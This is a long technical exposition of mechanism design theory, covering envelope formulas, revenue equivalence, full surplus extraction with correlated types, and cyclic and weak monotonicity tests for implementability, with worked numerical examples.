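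To test whether a change of scale can help, we subtract one option's value from the value of every other option. The differences must all be affine functions of a single function h(t). With two options there is only one difference, so the test always succeeds. In the language school, the new type is r = 4t(1 − t). Students who know 30% of the language and those who know 70% both have r = 0.84, so they value the class equally. The truthful rule admits everyone with r of at least 0.75, so it is monotone in r, and the value function is the larger of 0 and r − 0.75. The other rule gives the textbook to the student at 30% and the class to the student at 70%, even though neither is indifferent at the price charged.

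With three options, the test can fail. As we saw earlier, no change of scale makes both t and t² affine. Suppose a basic product is worth t, with t between 0 and 1, and an upgrade adds t². Both amounts rise with the type, so single crossing holds. If a seller charges 0.5 for the basic product and 0.5625 for the upgrade, types above 0.5 buy the product, types above 0.75 also buy the upgrade, and every type reports honestly. Single crossing therefore covers this case even though a change of scale does not. The language school is the opposite case, since a change of scale covers it but single crossing fails.

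Tan (2026), in *Screening with Product Mismatch*, studies products that suit some buyers better than others, such as tax-preparation services that range from basic software to full service by an expert. Products and types are numbers between 0 and 1. Type t's ideal product is t, and product y is worth

C(t) − k·m(|y − t|),

where C(t) is the value of the ideal product, m is an increasing, convex penalty for mismatch, and k measures how much mismatch matters. If m(z) = z²/2, the payoff equals k·y·t plus terms that depend on y alone or on t alone, so it is affine apart from C(t) − k·t²/2. If m(z) = z³ and there are products at 0, 1/2 and 1, no change of scale works. Single crossing holds in both cases because m is convex.

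Terms that depend only on the type still affect whether people take part. In Myerson's auction, checking the lowest type was enough because U never falls. In Tan's model, the slope of U is C′(t) minus the rate at which the mismatch penalty grows with t, and this slope can be negative. If C is constant and everyone gets a product below their ideal, U falls as t rises, and the highest types drop out first. The seller therefore has to check participation for every type.

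When C is constant, giving buyers a cheaper product than their ideal creates rents for lower types, so the seller offers a closer fit than would be efficient. When higher types also value their ideal product more, poorly fitting products can make imitating lower types less attractive to them, and the seller offers a worse fit than would be efficient.

### The formula as a first-order condition

The school's first rule satisfies the envelope formula even though half the students would lie. Sinander's converse theorem identifies what the formula still guarantees in such cases.

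If payoffs and the allocation rule are smooth, the textbook derivation shows that the slope of the honest payoff is g(x(t), t) plus the rate at which type t's payoff changes as its report rises from t. The formula therefore holds exactly when this rate is zero for almost every type, which is the usual first-order condition for an optimal report.

The first-order condition is not enough to guarantee honesty when the allocation jumps. Suppose everyone who reports at least c gets a good at price p, and the good is worth t to type t. For any type other than c, a slightly different report leads to the same outcome, so the first-order condition holds almost everywhere whatever the price. But only p = c makes honesty optimal. The smooth derivation that Apt and Heering criticised has the same problem.

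Sinander's solution is to consider many types at once. Let every type s between two types r and t report s + m instead of s, and add up their payoffs:

∫ᵣᵗ [v(x(s + m), s) − p(s + m)] ds.

The *outer first-order condition* requires that, for every r and t, the derivative of this total with respect to m be zero at m = 0. In the example with the jump, suppose c lies between r and t. A small increase in m makes the types just below c buy the good, and each gains about c − p. The derivative at m = 0 is therefore c − p, which is zero only if p = c.

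Under Sinander's conditions for the envelope theorem, the formula holds if and only if the outer first-order condition holds and the honest payoff is the integral of its own slope. The second requirement is necessary because the outer first-order condition concerns a total over many types, which no single type affects. If the mechanism fined only people who reported exactly 0.4, the total would not change, but the honest payoff would be discontinuous at 0.4.

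To prove this, Sinander splits the change in the honest payoff between s and s + m into a part due to the different report and a part due to the different type. The second part compares two neighbouring types that both receive x(s + m). Shifting the variable of integration by m turns x(s + m) into x(s), apart from small differences at the ends of the interval. The allocation is then fixed while the type changes, so this part converges to the integral of g(x(s), s), even if x jumps. It follows that the rate of change in the outer condition equals

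U(t) − U(r) − ∫ᵣᵗ g(x(s), s) ds,

where U is the honest payoff. This is zero for all r and t exactly when the envelope formula holds.

In the language school, a student slightly above the cutoff, at 1/2 + δ, gains 4δ² by reporting 1/2. As δ shrinks, this gain becomes negligible compared with the size of the lie, so the outer first-order condition holds even though a fluent speaker gains 1 from a large lie.

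The condition also compares each type's choice only with the choices of nearby types. In another of Sinander's examples, a good is free, people can take any amount x between 0 and 1, and type t values x at t·x. If everyone takes the same amount, the formula holds, even if that amount is zero and everyone would prefer more.

Milgrom and Segal explain the formula differently. According to Sinander, they rejected the traditional explanation because a derivative with respect to the choice usually makes no sense when the options have no structure. Their proof keeps the choice fixed and varies the type. It is shorter, but it assumes that every type chooses optimally, so it does not show how much optimality the formula itself implies. Sinander shows that the formula implies only local optimality, so a more general version of the traditional explanation is correct. Single crossing extends this guarantee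 against small lies to all lies.

For payoffs of the form v(x, t) − p, integral monotonicity already gives an exact test of truthfulness, so the converse theorem mainly helps us understand the formula. The theorem is more useful in Sinander's results on other preferences over money, where the simple proof from single crossing is not available.

### Types that change over time

Payoffs that are not affine in the type also arise when people learn more after their first report. Suppose a traveller buys a ticket today and can return it tomorrow for a refund of 1. Today the traveller expects the trip to be worth t. Tomorrow they will learn its actual value, which is uniformly distributed between t − 1/2 and t + 1/2, and will travel if it exceeds 1. The payoff from travelling is affine in the actual value, but the ticket's expected value today is not affine in t. Its slope is the probability of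 travelling, which rises from 0 at t = 1/2 to 1 at t = 3/2. The expected value is convex in t because the traveller can choose whether to travel after learning the trip's actual value.

Pavan and colleagues develop a general theory of such problems, in which people report new information in each period. Their envelope formula multiplies the direct effect of each period's type, from the current period onward, by an *impulse response*, then adds up the results. The impulse response measures how much that period's type changes when today's type rises. For the traveller it is 1. If each period's type is half the previous one plus independent noise, it is 1/2 after one period and 1/4 after two.

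Their main theorem on implementability covers *Markov* environments, in which a person's preferences and prospects depend on their current type but not on earlier ones. A rule is then implementable if and only if integral monotonicity holds for the report in each period. The Markov assumption matters because someone who has lied in the past faces the same choice as someone who reported the same things honestly and now has the same type. If honesty is optimal for one, it is optimal for the other, so it is enough to check one lie at a time.

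Here integral monotonicity almost never reduces to ordinary monotonicity, because a single report can affect the allocation in many periods. Under some assumptions about payoffs and how types evolve, a sufficient condition is *strong monotonicity*, which requires that a higher report not reduce the allocation in any period. Pavan and colleagues show that a weaker condition, *average monotonicity*, is also enough. Suppose there are two periods, no discounting, an impulse response of 1/2, and a payoff in each period equal to the type times the quantity received. A higher report today may reduce today's quantity by 0.3, as long as it raises tomorrow's expected quantity by at least 0.6.

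In one of their applications, a seller offers goods whose value bidders learn by using them. The revenue-maximising allocation there violates strong monotonicity but satisfies average monotonicity, so payments exist that make it truthful.

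## When the allocation does not determine the payments

So far, the envelope formula has determined every payment from the allocation rule and the lowest type's payoff, whether payoffs are affine or curved. This requires that types fill an interval, that values change smoothly with the type, and that each participant's beliefs about the others do not depend on their own type. If one of these conditions fails, very different payments may make truthful reporting optimal under the same allocation rule.

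### Gaps between types

A buyer values a painting at either 1 or 2, and the seller wants to sell only if the value is 2. If the buyer pays nothing when there is no sale, any price from 1 to 2 gives the buyer no reason to misreport. As in the earlier example with three possible values, the corner of the value function can lie anywhere in the gap between the two values.

A seller who wants to maximise revenue will charge 2. Skreta's *Optimal Auctions with General Distributions* (2007) extends this choice to auctions in which some values never occur. It adds the missing types and gives each the allocation of the nearest actual type below it. In the example, all the added types get nothing, so the allocation jumps at 2 and Myerson's formula gives a price of 2.

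The seller never has to accept a lower payment from one type to get a higher payment from another. Chung and Olszewski (2007), in *A non-differentiable approach to revenue equivalence*, show this using a new rule that charges each type the most it pays under any truthful payment rule that all types accept. Suppose type t could gain by reporting s under the new rule. Some truthful rule charges t almost as much as the new rule and charges s no more, so t would gain from the same lie under that rule, which contradicts its being truthful.

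### A test for unique payments

Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2008), in *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence*, give a test that works for any set of types and outcomes. Hold the other participants' reports fixed, and let

ℓ(s, t) = v(x(t), t) − v(x(s), t)

be the extra value that type t gets from its own allocation compared with that of type s. Honesty requires p(t) − p(s) ≤ ℓ(s, t), since otherwise t would report s. A third type z may give a tighter limit, because p(t) − p(s) is also at most ℓ(s, z) + ℓ(z, t). Let D(s, t) be the tightest limit that any chain of types from s to t gives. The payment difference p(t) − p(s) must then lie between −D(t, s) and D(s, t). Heydenreich and colleagues prove that an implementable rule has unique payments, up to a constant, exactly when these two bounds are equal for every pair of types.

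For the painting, D(1, 2) = 2 and D(2, 1) = −1, so the price can be anything from 1 to 2. Adding a buyer with a value of 1.5 halves this range. The price must be at least 1.5 if this buyer doesn't get the painting and at most 1.5 if they do. Adding more types in between narrows the range further, and when types fill an interval, payments are unique, as we saw earlier.

Chung and Olszewski ask when every implementable rule has unique payments. If the number of outcomes is finite, this fails exactly when we can find two groups of outcomes, and prices for them, such that:

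- every type has a favourite in one group that it prefers to everything in the other group by more than some fixed margin;
- each group contains the favourite of at least one type.

Suppose the options on the seller's menu fall into two groups, each chosen by some types, and every type prefers its own choice to anything in the other group by at least some fixed margin. The seller could raise all prices in one group by half that margin and lower all prices in the other by the same amount, and no buyer would gain by switching. No such split exists if the set of types is connected and values vary continuously with type, because some type would have to be indifferent between the groups.

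A connected type space is sufficient for unique payments, but not necessary. In an example from Chung and Olszewski, an employer assigns a worker to one of two tasks. The first costs the worker p, an input price between 0 and 1, and the second costs d·p, where d is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the worker's ability. The types lie on three separate line segments, but the worker's choice depends only on the difference in cost, (d − 1)·p. This difference takes every value between −1 and 1, so payments are unique. If the second task also had a fixed cost of 2d, the difference would be below 0 for d = 0 and equal to 2 for d = 1. An employer who wanted only workers with d = 0 to do the second task could then set the extra pay for it anywhere from 0 to 2.

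When the designer can also use lotteries over three or more outcomes, Chung and Olszewski's theorem requires a stronger condition than connectedness. Any type must be reachable from any other in arbitrarily short steps whose total length stays below a fixed limit. They leave open whether connectedness alone is enough.

### Kinks in the value of an allocation

A bus company is planning a stop on a road that runs from 0 to 1. A resident who lives at t has the payoff −|x − t| − p if the stop is at x and the resident pays p. The company asks where the resident lives and builds the stop there, so x(t) = t. A resident who names s instead walks a distance of |s − t|, so lying is worthwhile only if it lowers the payment by more than that. Residents therefore have no incentive to lie exactly when p(t) − p(s) ≤ |t − s| for every pair, which means that the slope of p must stay between −1 and 1. If a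 resident at 0 pays nothing, a resident at 1 could pay or receive any amount up to 1.

The type space here has no gaps, but intermediate types do not tighten the limit on p(t) − p(s). That limit is |t − s| in both directions, and the limits for a chain of short steps from s to t add up to the same total. In the auction, by contrast, the slack in each step is the product of a small change in type and a change in allocation, so the total slack disappears as the steps get shorter.

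The difference comes from a kink in the resident's payoff. For a fixed stop x, the payoff rises in t until t = x and then falls. The value function U must touch this curve at t = x and lie nowhere below it. Because the curve has a kink, U can have any slope from −1 to 1 at t = x.

A convex kink, shaped like a V, does not leave this freedom. A curve that touches the bottom of a V from above must also have a kink there. But if values change with the type at a bounded rate, U has a derivative at almost every type, so only a negligible set of types can receive an allocation whose value has a convex kink at that type. Suppose the resident wanted to live far from the stop and had the payoff |x − t| − p. No payments could then make the company's rule truthful, because residents at different points s and t would each have to pay at least |t − s| less than the other.

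Carbajal and Ely show that convex kinks arise when people can make further choices after the mechanism ends. For example, a firm may buy an input and then decide which of several markets to enter. If the profit in each market varies smoothly with the firm's type, the value of the input is the highest of several smooth curves. Such a maximum has only convex kinks, so payments are unique.

Concave kinks matter only if the allocation rule places many types at them. Suppose the company can build only at multiples of 0.01. If it rounds the resident's location to the nearest site, all sites must have the same price, because residents close to the midpoint between two sites, on either side, would otherwise prefer the cheaper one. If it always rounds down, each site must cost 0.01 more than the one before. If it always rounds up, each must cost 0.01 less. All three rules are close to x(t) = t, yet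 each has only one possible payment schedule, with an average slope of 0, 1 or −1 respectively. Carbajal and Ely prove that, under mild conditions, payments are unique whenever the number of possible allocations is finite.

With the same preferences, payments can therefore be unique under one allocation rule and not under another. Heydenreich and colleagues study a supplier who divides one unit of a good among retailers. A retailer with demand t loses t − q if it receives a smaller quantity q, and gains nothing from a surplus. Suppose the other retailers want 0.5 in total. If the supplier divides the good in proportion to demand, this retailer gets t/(t + 0.5), which equals t only when t is 0.5, so payments are unique. If the supplier never gives a retailer more than it asked for, every demand up to 0.5 is met exactly, and payments may rise with demand at any rate between 0 and 1 over that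 range.

### A range in place of a formula

Carbajal and Ely replace the slope in the envelope formula with a range of slopes. For each type z, take the allocation x(z) and measure how fast its value changes as the type moves slightly to the right of z and slightly to the left. Let k(z) be any integrable function that lies between the right-hand slope and the left-hand slope. If values change with the type at a bounded rate, and apart from a technical condition, a rule is implementable with value function U if and only if some such k satisfies

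U(t) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵗ k(z) dz

and, for every s < t,

v(x(s), t) − v(x(s), s) ≤ ∫ₛᵗ k(z) dz ≤ v(x(t), t) − v(x(t), s).

The second condition is a version of integral monotonicity. If two truthful payment rules have the same allocation rule and give the lowest type the same payoff, their payoffs for type t can differ by at most the area between the two slopes. For the bus stop, this area is 2t, and the payments −t and t attain the bound.

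The range of possible U(t) is sometimes narrower than the area bound allows. In another of Carbajal and Ely's examples, type t gains t from each unit of a good up to a quantity of t and loses t from each further unit. The rule gives each type its ideal quantity. The slopes at the kink are t and 3t, so if U(0) is zero, the area bound allows U(t) to be anything from t²/2 to 3t²/2. But type 0 is indifferent to the good, so it would misreport its type to get any subsidy that came with it. Payments therefore cannot be negative, and U(t) is at most t², the value of the quantity type t receives.

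A seller can profit from the freedom to choose payments. Carbajal and Ely consider a loss-averse buyer whose type t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The seller can supply any quantity x up to 1 at no cost, and the buyer values each unit at t. The buyer also expects to get a quantity of t and suffers a loss of λ for each unit by which x falls short. With λ = 1/2, a buyer who gets nothing has a payoff of −t/2.

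Without loss aversion, the seller would offer one unit at a price of 0.5 and earn 0.25 on average. With loss aversion, the best rule gives nothing to types below 1/4, exactly t to types between 1/4 and 3/4, and one unit to types above 3/4. In the middle range, the marginal price at quantity t must be at least t, or type t would buy more, and at most t + 1/2, or type t would buy less. The seller charges t + 1/2. A quarter of a unit then costs 0.1875, three quarters cost 0.6875 and a whole unit costs 0.875, for average revenue of about 0.427.

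Types between 1/2 and 3/4 get less than they would without loss aversion. This helps the seller because a higher type that imitated them would get less than it expected, so it is willing to pay more for a whole unit.

A planner may instead use the freedom to avoid payments. In Carbajal and Ely's example, a planner chooses where to build a library in a square city with two residents, whose travel costs are the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances. Total travel is lowest whenever each coordinate of the library lies between those of the two homes. If the planner uses the smaller of the two homes' coordinates in each direction, many payment rules induce truthful reports, including one with no payments. If the planner builds strictly between the two homes, each resident's payment is unique up to a term that depends only on the other resident's report, and payments cannot be zero everywhere.

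### Correlated types

When bidders' values are correlated, a bidder's own value is evidence about what the others will report. A bidder of type t who reports s then expects

t·Q(s, t) − P(s, t),

where the chance of winning Q and the average payment P depend on the true type as well as the report. For a fixed report, this payoff need not be affine in t, and even if it is, its slope need not be the chance of winning. Chung and Olszewski point out that their results for several participants, like earlier ones, do not cover this case.

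The dominant-strategy formula still holds for each combination of rival reports, but it does not determine a term in the bidder's payment that depends only on those reports. The average of this term is the same for every type of bidder if types are independent, but varies with the bidder's type if they are correlated, so the seller can then use the term as a bet that different types value differently.

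Myerson gives an example with two bidders, each of whom values an object at 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. A bidder therefore believes that the other has the same value with probability 2/3. The seller uses the following rules:

- If both report 100, a coin toss decides who buys the object for 100.
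- If only one reports 100, that bidder buys the object for 100, and the other pays 30 and gets nothing.
- If both report 10, a coin toss decides who gets the object. The winner also receives 5, and the loser receives 15.

The seller in effect sells the object at the highest reported value and makes anyone who reports 10 accept a side bet. That bidder pays 30 if the other reports 100 and receives 15 if the other reports 10. For a bidder whose value is 10, the bet is worth (2/3) × 15 − (1/3) × 30 = 0. For a bidder whose value is 100, it is worth (1/3) × 15 − (2/3) × 30 = −15. This exactly cancels the expected gain of 15 that the second bidder would get from claiming a value of 10, which would give them a 1/6 chance of buying the object for 90 less than it is worth to them.

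Both types expect a payoff of zero, and the object always goes to a bidder with the highest value. The seller earns 70 on average, which is the entire value of the object to the winner. A second-price auction allocates the object in the same way and also gives the lower type a payoff of zero, but it earns only 40. Part of the difference comes from the gap between the values 10 and 100, which lets the seller raise revenue from this allocation to 55 even if no honest bidder may ever lose money. Raising it further, to 70, requires side bets.

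### Objections to full extraction

Crémer and McLean showed in the 1980s that such schemes work for almost all distributions with a fixed finite number of types. Economists have generally doubted that sellers could use the schemes. Ollár and Penta (2025), in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*, quote Crémer and McLean themselves as saying that intuition and informal evidence suggest the result is "counterfactual".

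One problem is that the bets can be very large. If the other bidder in Myerson's example has the same value with probability 0.51 instead of 2/3, deterring the same lie requires a bidder who reports 10 to risk paying about 562 for a chance to receive about 540, although the object is worth at most 100. The bet grows as the correlation weakens. Danau and Vinella note that the classic results apply to people without limited liability, whose losses are not capped. Myerson expects less extreme auctions to be optimal if bidders are risk averse. In the original example, a seller who is not allowed to pay bidders earns at most 66⅔ on average, by keeping the object when both report 10 and otherwise selling it for 100.

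Myerson's scheme also has a second equilibrium, in which both bidders always claim a value of 10, although other optimal payments can eliminate it.

Another objection is that full extraction depends on the assumption that a person's beliefs uniquely determine their preferences, as Neeman (2004) shows. Suppose one type of bidder values the object at 60 and another at 100, but both have the same beliefs about their rivals. Any side bet is worth the same to both, so it cannot stop the second from imitating the first. If the first wins with probability 1/2, the second's payoff must be at least 20 higher than the first's. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, find that the earlier conclusion about almost all distributions relies on a family of distributions that is not convex. In a convex family, full extraction typically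 fails if the family contains at least one distribution in which beliefs do not determine preferences.

The seller must also know the bidders' beliefs exactly. Ollár and Penta study the case where the designer knows only some features of these beliefs. In one of their examples, a government spends t + r on reducing pollution, where t and r are the types of two participants and lie between 0 and 1. The government knows only that each participant expects the other's type to be, on average, half their own.

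One participant loses t for every unit spent. Spending rises with this participant's report while their willingness to accept it falls, so no payments would make honesty optimal if beliefs did not depend on types. But suppose the government pays this participant 4sr − s²/2 when they report s and the other reports r. Since r averages t/2, the expected payoff from reporting s is

−t·(s + t/2) + 2st − s²/2 = st − s²/2 − t²/2,

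which is largest at s = t. Ollár and Penta prove that, under some smoothness conditions, payments of this kind can make any allocation rule truthful. The designer only needs to know how the expected value of some function of the others' types changes with a participant's own type, and this expected value must always rise or always fall.

That knowledge is not generally enough for full extraction. The other participant gains t from every unit spent. If type 0 pays nothing, the government can charge type t at most t² on average, which it does by setting the payment at 2sr. That leaves type t with a payoff of t²/2. If the government also knew that each participant thinks the other's type is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and their own, it could add a charge of 3r²/2, which averages t²/2 and takes the rest. If beliefs had the same average but a wider spread, the added charge would cost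 some participants more than they gain, and they would refuse to take part.

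## Several dimensions: which allocation rules can be made truthful

In the earlier example of a seller with a painting and a vase, the buyer's type is the pair t = (t₁, t₂) of the buyer's values for the two objects. The allocation is also a pair, x = (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the chance of getting the painting and x₂ is the chance of getting the vase. If owning one object does not change the value of the other, the buyer's payoff is t·x − p, where t·x now means t₁x₁ + t₂x₂.

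Much of the one-dimensional theory carries over. The payoff lines become planes, and U, the height of the highest plane, is still convex. Truthful reporting is optimal exactly when x(s) is a subgradient of U at every s. In two dimensions, this means that the two entries of x(s) are the slopes of a plane that touches U at s and lies nowhere above it. Every convex function with feasible slopes still comes from a truthful mechanism.

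With several dimensions, however, it is harder to tell from x alone whether a rule is implementable. When the type is one number, we can integrate any nondecreasing x to get a convex U. When it is two numbers, x₁ and x₂ must be the slopes of the same function, and monotonicity does not guarantee this.

### A monotone rule that no payments can support

In several dimensions, a rule is monotone if (t − s)·(x(t) − x(s)) ≥ 0 for every pair of types. As before, this is what we get by writing the truth-telling inequality in both directions and adding. The following rule satisfies it for values between 0 and 1:

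x(t) = (0.5 + 0.1t₁ − 0.3t₂, 0.5 + 0.3t₁ + 0.1t₂).

A higher value for either object slightly raises the chance of getting that object. A higher value for the painting also raises the chance of getting the vase, but a higher value for the vase lowers the chance of getting the painting. These cross effects cancel in the product (t − s)·(x(t) − x(s)), which equals 0.1 times the squared distance between s and t.

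Now take three types. Type (0, 0) gets (0.5, 0.5), type (1, 0) gets (0.6, 0.8), and type (0, 1) gets (0.2, 0.6). Each can imitate another:

- Type (1, 0) can report (0, 0), whose allocation is worth 0.5 more to it, so U(1, 0) ≥ U(0, 0) + 0.5.
- Type (0, 1) can report (1, 0). It values that allocation at 0.8 instead of 0.6, so U(0, 1) ≥ U(1, 0) + 0.2.
- Type (0, 0) can report (0, 1). It values that allocation at 0 instead of 0.6, so U(0, 0) ≥ U(0, 1) − 0.6.

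Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 0.1, so no payments can make the rule truthful.

Myerson's lemma still applies along any straight line through the square, and applying it to the edges shows where the conflict comes from. U must rise by the integral of x₁, which is 0.55, along the bottom edge from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and then by the integral of x₂, which is 0.85, up the right-hand edge to (1, 1). The total is 1.4. Going up the left-hand edge and then along the top gives 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.8. Each edge has payments that make the rule truthful along that edge, but together they assign two different payoffs to type (1, 1).

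If a smooth rule's components x₁ and x₂ are the slopes of U, then ∂x₁/∂t₂ and ∂x₂/∂t₁ are the same second derivative of U, so they must be equal. In the example they are −0.3 and 0.3, so the rule is not implementable. Archer and Kleinberg note that when the set of types is convex, a smooth rule is implementable exactly when its matrix of derivatives is symmetric and positive semidefinite. Positive semidefiniteness is the smooth version of monotonicity. Dropping both cross terms from the example gives an implementable rule, with U(t) = 0.5(t₁ + t₂) + 0.05(t₁² + t₂²).

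Consumer theory has the same gap between monotonicity and symmetry. The weak axiom of revealed preference compares a consumer's choices two at a time, while the strong axiom also rules out longer cycles. Border (2019) explains in *Monotone mappings*, lecture notes on convex analysis, that the weak axiom makes a certain matrix of demand responses negative semidefinite, but the strong axiom is needed to make it symmetric.

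### Rochet's theorem

Rochet's 1987 paper gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. With v(x, t) again the value of allocation x to type t, an allocation rule is implementable if and only if, for every finite cycle of types s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that returns to sₙ₊₁ = s₀,

Σ [v(x(sⱼ), sⱼ₊₁) − v(x(sⱼ), sⱼ)] ≤ 0, where the sum runs from j = 0 to n.

This is *cyclic monotonicity*. To prove that it is necessary, we repeat the argument for the three types. Type sⱼ₊₁ must do at least as well by telling the truth as by reporting sⱼ:

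U(sⱼ₊₁) ≥ U(sⱼ) + v(x(sⱼ), sⱼ₊₁) − v(x(sⱼ), sⱼ).

When we add these inequalities around the cycle, every U appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves the condition.

We can also picture the types as people in a circle, each holding their own allocation and the bill for it. If everyone passes both to the next person, total payments stay the same. Under a truthful mechanism nobody prefers their neighbour's allocation and bill to their own, so the total value of the allocations cannot rise. In the example, the three types value their own allocations at 0, 0.6 and 0.6, a total of 1.2. If (0, 0) passes its allocation to (1, 0), (1, 0) to (0, 1), and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), the total rises to 1.3. A swap between any two types lowers the total below 1.2.

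Rochet stresses that the theorem assumes only that preferences are quasilinear. The types and allocations can be any sets, and values need not be affine, convex or even continuous in the type. In the 1960s, Rockafellar had proved the theorem for payoffs of the form t·x, as a result about convex functions. Rochet realised that it holds for arbitrary values, and recalls that Rockafellar encouraged the generalisation. Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, extend the condition to preferences that are not quasilinear.

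The theorem also covers bidders whose values depend on one another's information. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) adapts the proof to cycles in which only one bidder's information changes. If no such cycle violates the condition, there are payments that make honest reporting optimal for each bidder whatever the others know, as long as they report honestly too.

### Payments from shortest paths

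To show that cyclic monotonicity is sufficient, we construct payments. As in the test for unique payments, let ℓ(s, t) = v(x(t), t) − v(x(s), t), so that honesty requires p(t) − p(s) ≤ ℓ(s, t). We can treat ℓ(s, t) as the length of a road from s to t, although some lengths may be negative. Cyclic monotonicity means that no round trip has a negative total length. The length of the shortest route from s to t is D(s, t), the tightest upper limit on p(t) − p(s) that any chain of types gives.

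Choose any type a as the starting point and charge each type p(t) = D(a, t). These payments are finite because every route from a to t becomes a round trip when we add the direct road back, so its length is at least −ℓ(t, a). They are also truthful. One way to reach t is to take the shortest route to s and then the direct road from s to t, so

D(a, t) ≤ D(a, s) + ℓ(s, t),

and this is the condition that keeps type t from reporting s. No truthful payments that charge type a nothing can charge any other type more than these do.

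*Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) gives an example that shows both how the construction works and how it can fail. A theatre has three types of customer. The first values one ticket at 55 and two together at 70, the second values them at 60 and 85, and the third at 40 and 75. The theatre wants to give these types no tickets, one ticket and two tickets respectively.

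Suitable prices exist for any two of these types, but not for all three. One ticket must cost at least 55, or the first type would buy it. Two tickets must cost at least 25 more than one, or the second type would buy both. Two tickets therefore cost at least 80, which is more than the third type will pay.

If the third type valued two tickets at 83, there would be a solution. The direct routes from the first type have length 60 to the second type and 83 to the third. The route to the second type through the third is shorter, at 83 − 25 = 58. The prices are therefore 58 for one ticket and 83 for two. If one ticket cost 60 instead, the second type would rather have two.

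When values have the form t·x, this construction makes U a supremum (least upper bound) of affine functions. The payoff that remains after these payments is the supremum, over all chains of types s₁, …, sₙ, of

a·x(a) + (s₁ − a)·x(a) + (s₂ − s₁)·x(s₁) + … + (t − sₙ)·x(sₙ).

For a fixed chain, only the last term depends on t, and it is affine in t. Border compares these sums to the sums that approximate an integral. In one dimension, a chain of equal steps up from a gives the rectangles that fit under the graph in Myerson's proof.

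### From long cycles to small triangles

Cyclic monotonicity is much harder to check than monotonicity. Ten types have only 45 pairs but more than a million longer cycles. A computer can look for a negative cycle without listing them all, but this does not help a designer who has a formula for x and infinitely many types. In 2008, Archer and Kleinberg knew of only one case in algorithmic mechanism design where researchers had designed a mechanism by enforcing the cycle inequalities directly.

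When types form a convex set and values have the form t·x, Archer and Kleinberg show that it is enough to check pairs of types and small triangles. If a closed loop of types is cut into short steps, the sum in Rochet's condition approximates the integral of x around the loop, so for an implementable rule this integral cannot be positive. Reversing the direction flips its sign, so it cannot be negative either and must be zero. In the example with the painting and the vase, the integral around the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.3, so that rule is not implementable.

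Conversely, suppose a rule is monotone and its loop integrals are zero. Monotonicity implies that (t − s)·x(s) is at most the integral of x along the segment from s to t. The sum for any cycle is therefore at most the integral around the polygon that joins its types, which is zero. It is enough to check that the integrals around small triangles are zero, because we can cut any polygon into triangles, and those into smaller ones. When we add up the integrals around the small triangles, we go along each interior side once in each direction, so these sides cancel.

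A triangle lies in a plane, so a rule is implementable on a convex set of types if it is implementable on every two-dimensional slice. A second dimension therefore adds a new requirement, but further dimensions add no other kind. Berger and colleagues prove the same result for values that are not linear in the type, provided that payments along each line segment are unique up to a constant.

### When comparing pairs is enough

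In many auctions, the longer cycles take care of themselves. For general values, monotonicity becomes *weak monotonicity*, which requires that no two types could raise their total value by exchanging allocations:

v(x(s), s) + v(x(t), t) ≥ v(x(t), s) + v(x(s), t).

Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that weak monotonicity suffices when there are finitely many outcomes, the rule does not use lotteries, and the set of types is large enough. A type is again a list of values. In one version of the theorem, every list of non-negative values is possible if it respects a given partial order, such as a larger bundle being worth at least as much as any smaller one it contains. This version covers auctions of several different objects. Another covers identical units whose values have upper limits, with or without the assumption that each further unit is worth relatively less. The theatre example does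 not contradict these theorems because it has only three types.

In 2005, Saks and Yu proved more generally that if the number of outcomes is finite and the set of possible value lists is convex, checking pairs of value lists is enough to tell whether an allocation rule can be made truthful. Checking pairs is therefore still enough under any linear restrictions on values, such as a limit on how much two objects together can be worth.

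A proof by Berger and colleagues shows why a finite number of outcomes helps. Divide the types into regions according to the outcome they get, and suppose that all the regions meet at some type z. Let the price of each outcome be its value to z. If type s gets outcome A, it must prefer A to any other outcome B at these prices. There are types arbitrarily close to z that get B, and comparing s with them gives, by weak monotonicity and continuity,

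v(A, s) − v(B, s) ≥ v(A, z) − v(B, z),

where the right-hand side is the difference in price. In general, not all the regions meet at one type. But if there are finitely many outcomes, every type has a neighbourhood that contains only outcomes whose regions touch that type, so the rule is implementable near every type. On a convex set, the argument with triangles then extends this to all types.

The rule for the painting and the vase avoids this argument because it gives every type a different lottery. In a supplement to their paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues give a similar example, suggested by a referee, and point out that the assumption of finitely many outcomes is crucial. If the seller instead divides the square of types into four equal squares and gives every type the allocation of the centre of its square, comparing pairs of types is enough to reveal the problem. Type (0.49, 0.49)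 then gets (0.45, 0.6) and type (0.51, 0.01) gets (0.5, 0.75), and exchanging these allocations would raise their total value by about 0.07. A finer grid would still leave some violations of this kind, because the theorem also holds for rules with finitely many lotteries.

### Values that are not linear in the type

Lists of values form a convex set in many auctions, but they may not when values are nonlinear in the type, as in the example of objects worth t and t². Berger and colleagues extended Saks and Yu's theorem to this case in 2017. They assume that the types themselves form a convex set, that each outcome's value is continuous in the type, and that there are finitely many outcomes. A rule is then implementable if and only if it is implementable along every line segment in the set of types.

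This reduces a problem with many dimensions to a family of problems with one. If values also satisfy the conditions of the envelope theorem, integral monotonicity on each segment is an exact test. Weak monotonicity is not enough, as one of their examples shows. Types lie between 0 and 1, and there are three outcomes:

- A is worth nothing up to t = 2/3, and 3t − 2 above that.
- B is worth 3t.
- C is worth 2 − 3t up to t = 1/3, and 3t above that.

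The rule is weakly monotone and gives A to types up to 1/3, B to types from there up to 2/3, and C to the rest. Type 1/3 values B at 1 more than A, so B must cost 1 more than A to make truth-telling optimal. Type 2/3 values B and C equally, so they must cost the same. C therefore costs 1 more than A, but type 0 values it at 2 more than A and would gain by misreporting. If only types 0 and 1 existed, the seller could charge 2 more for C than for A, and both types would report truthfully.

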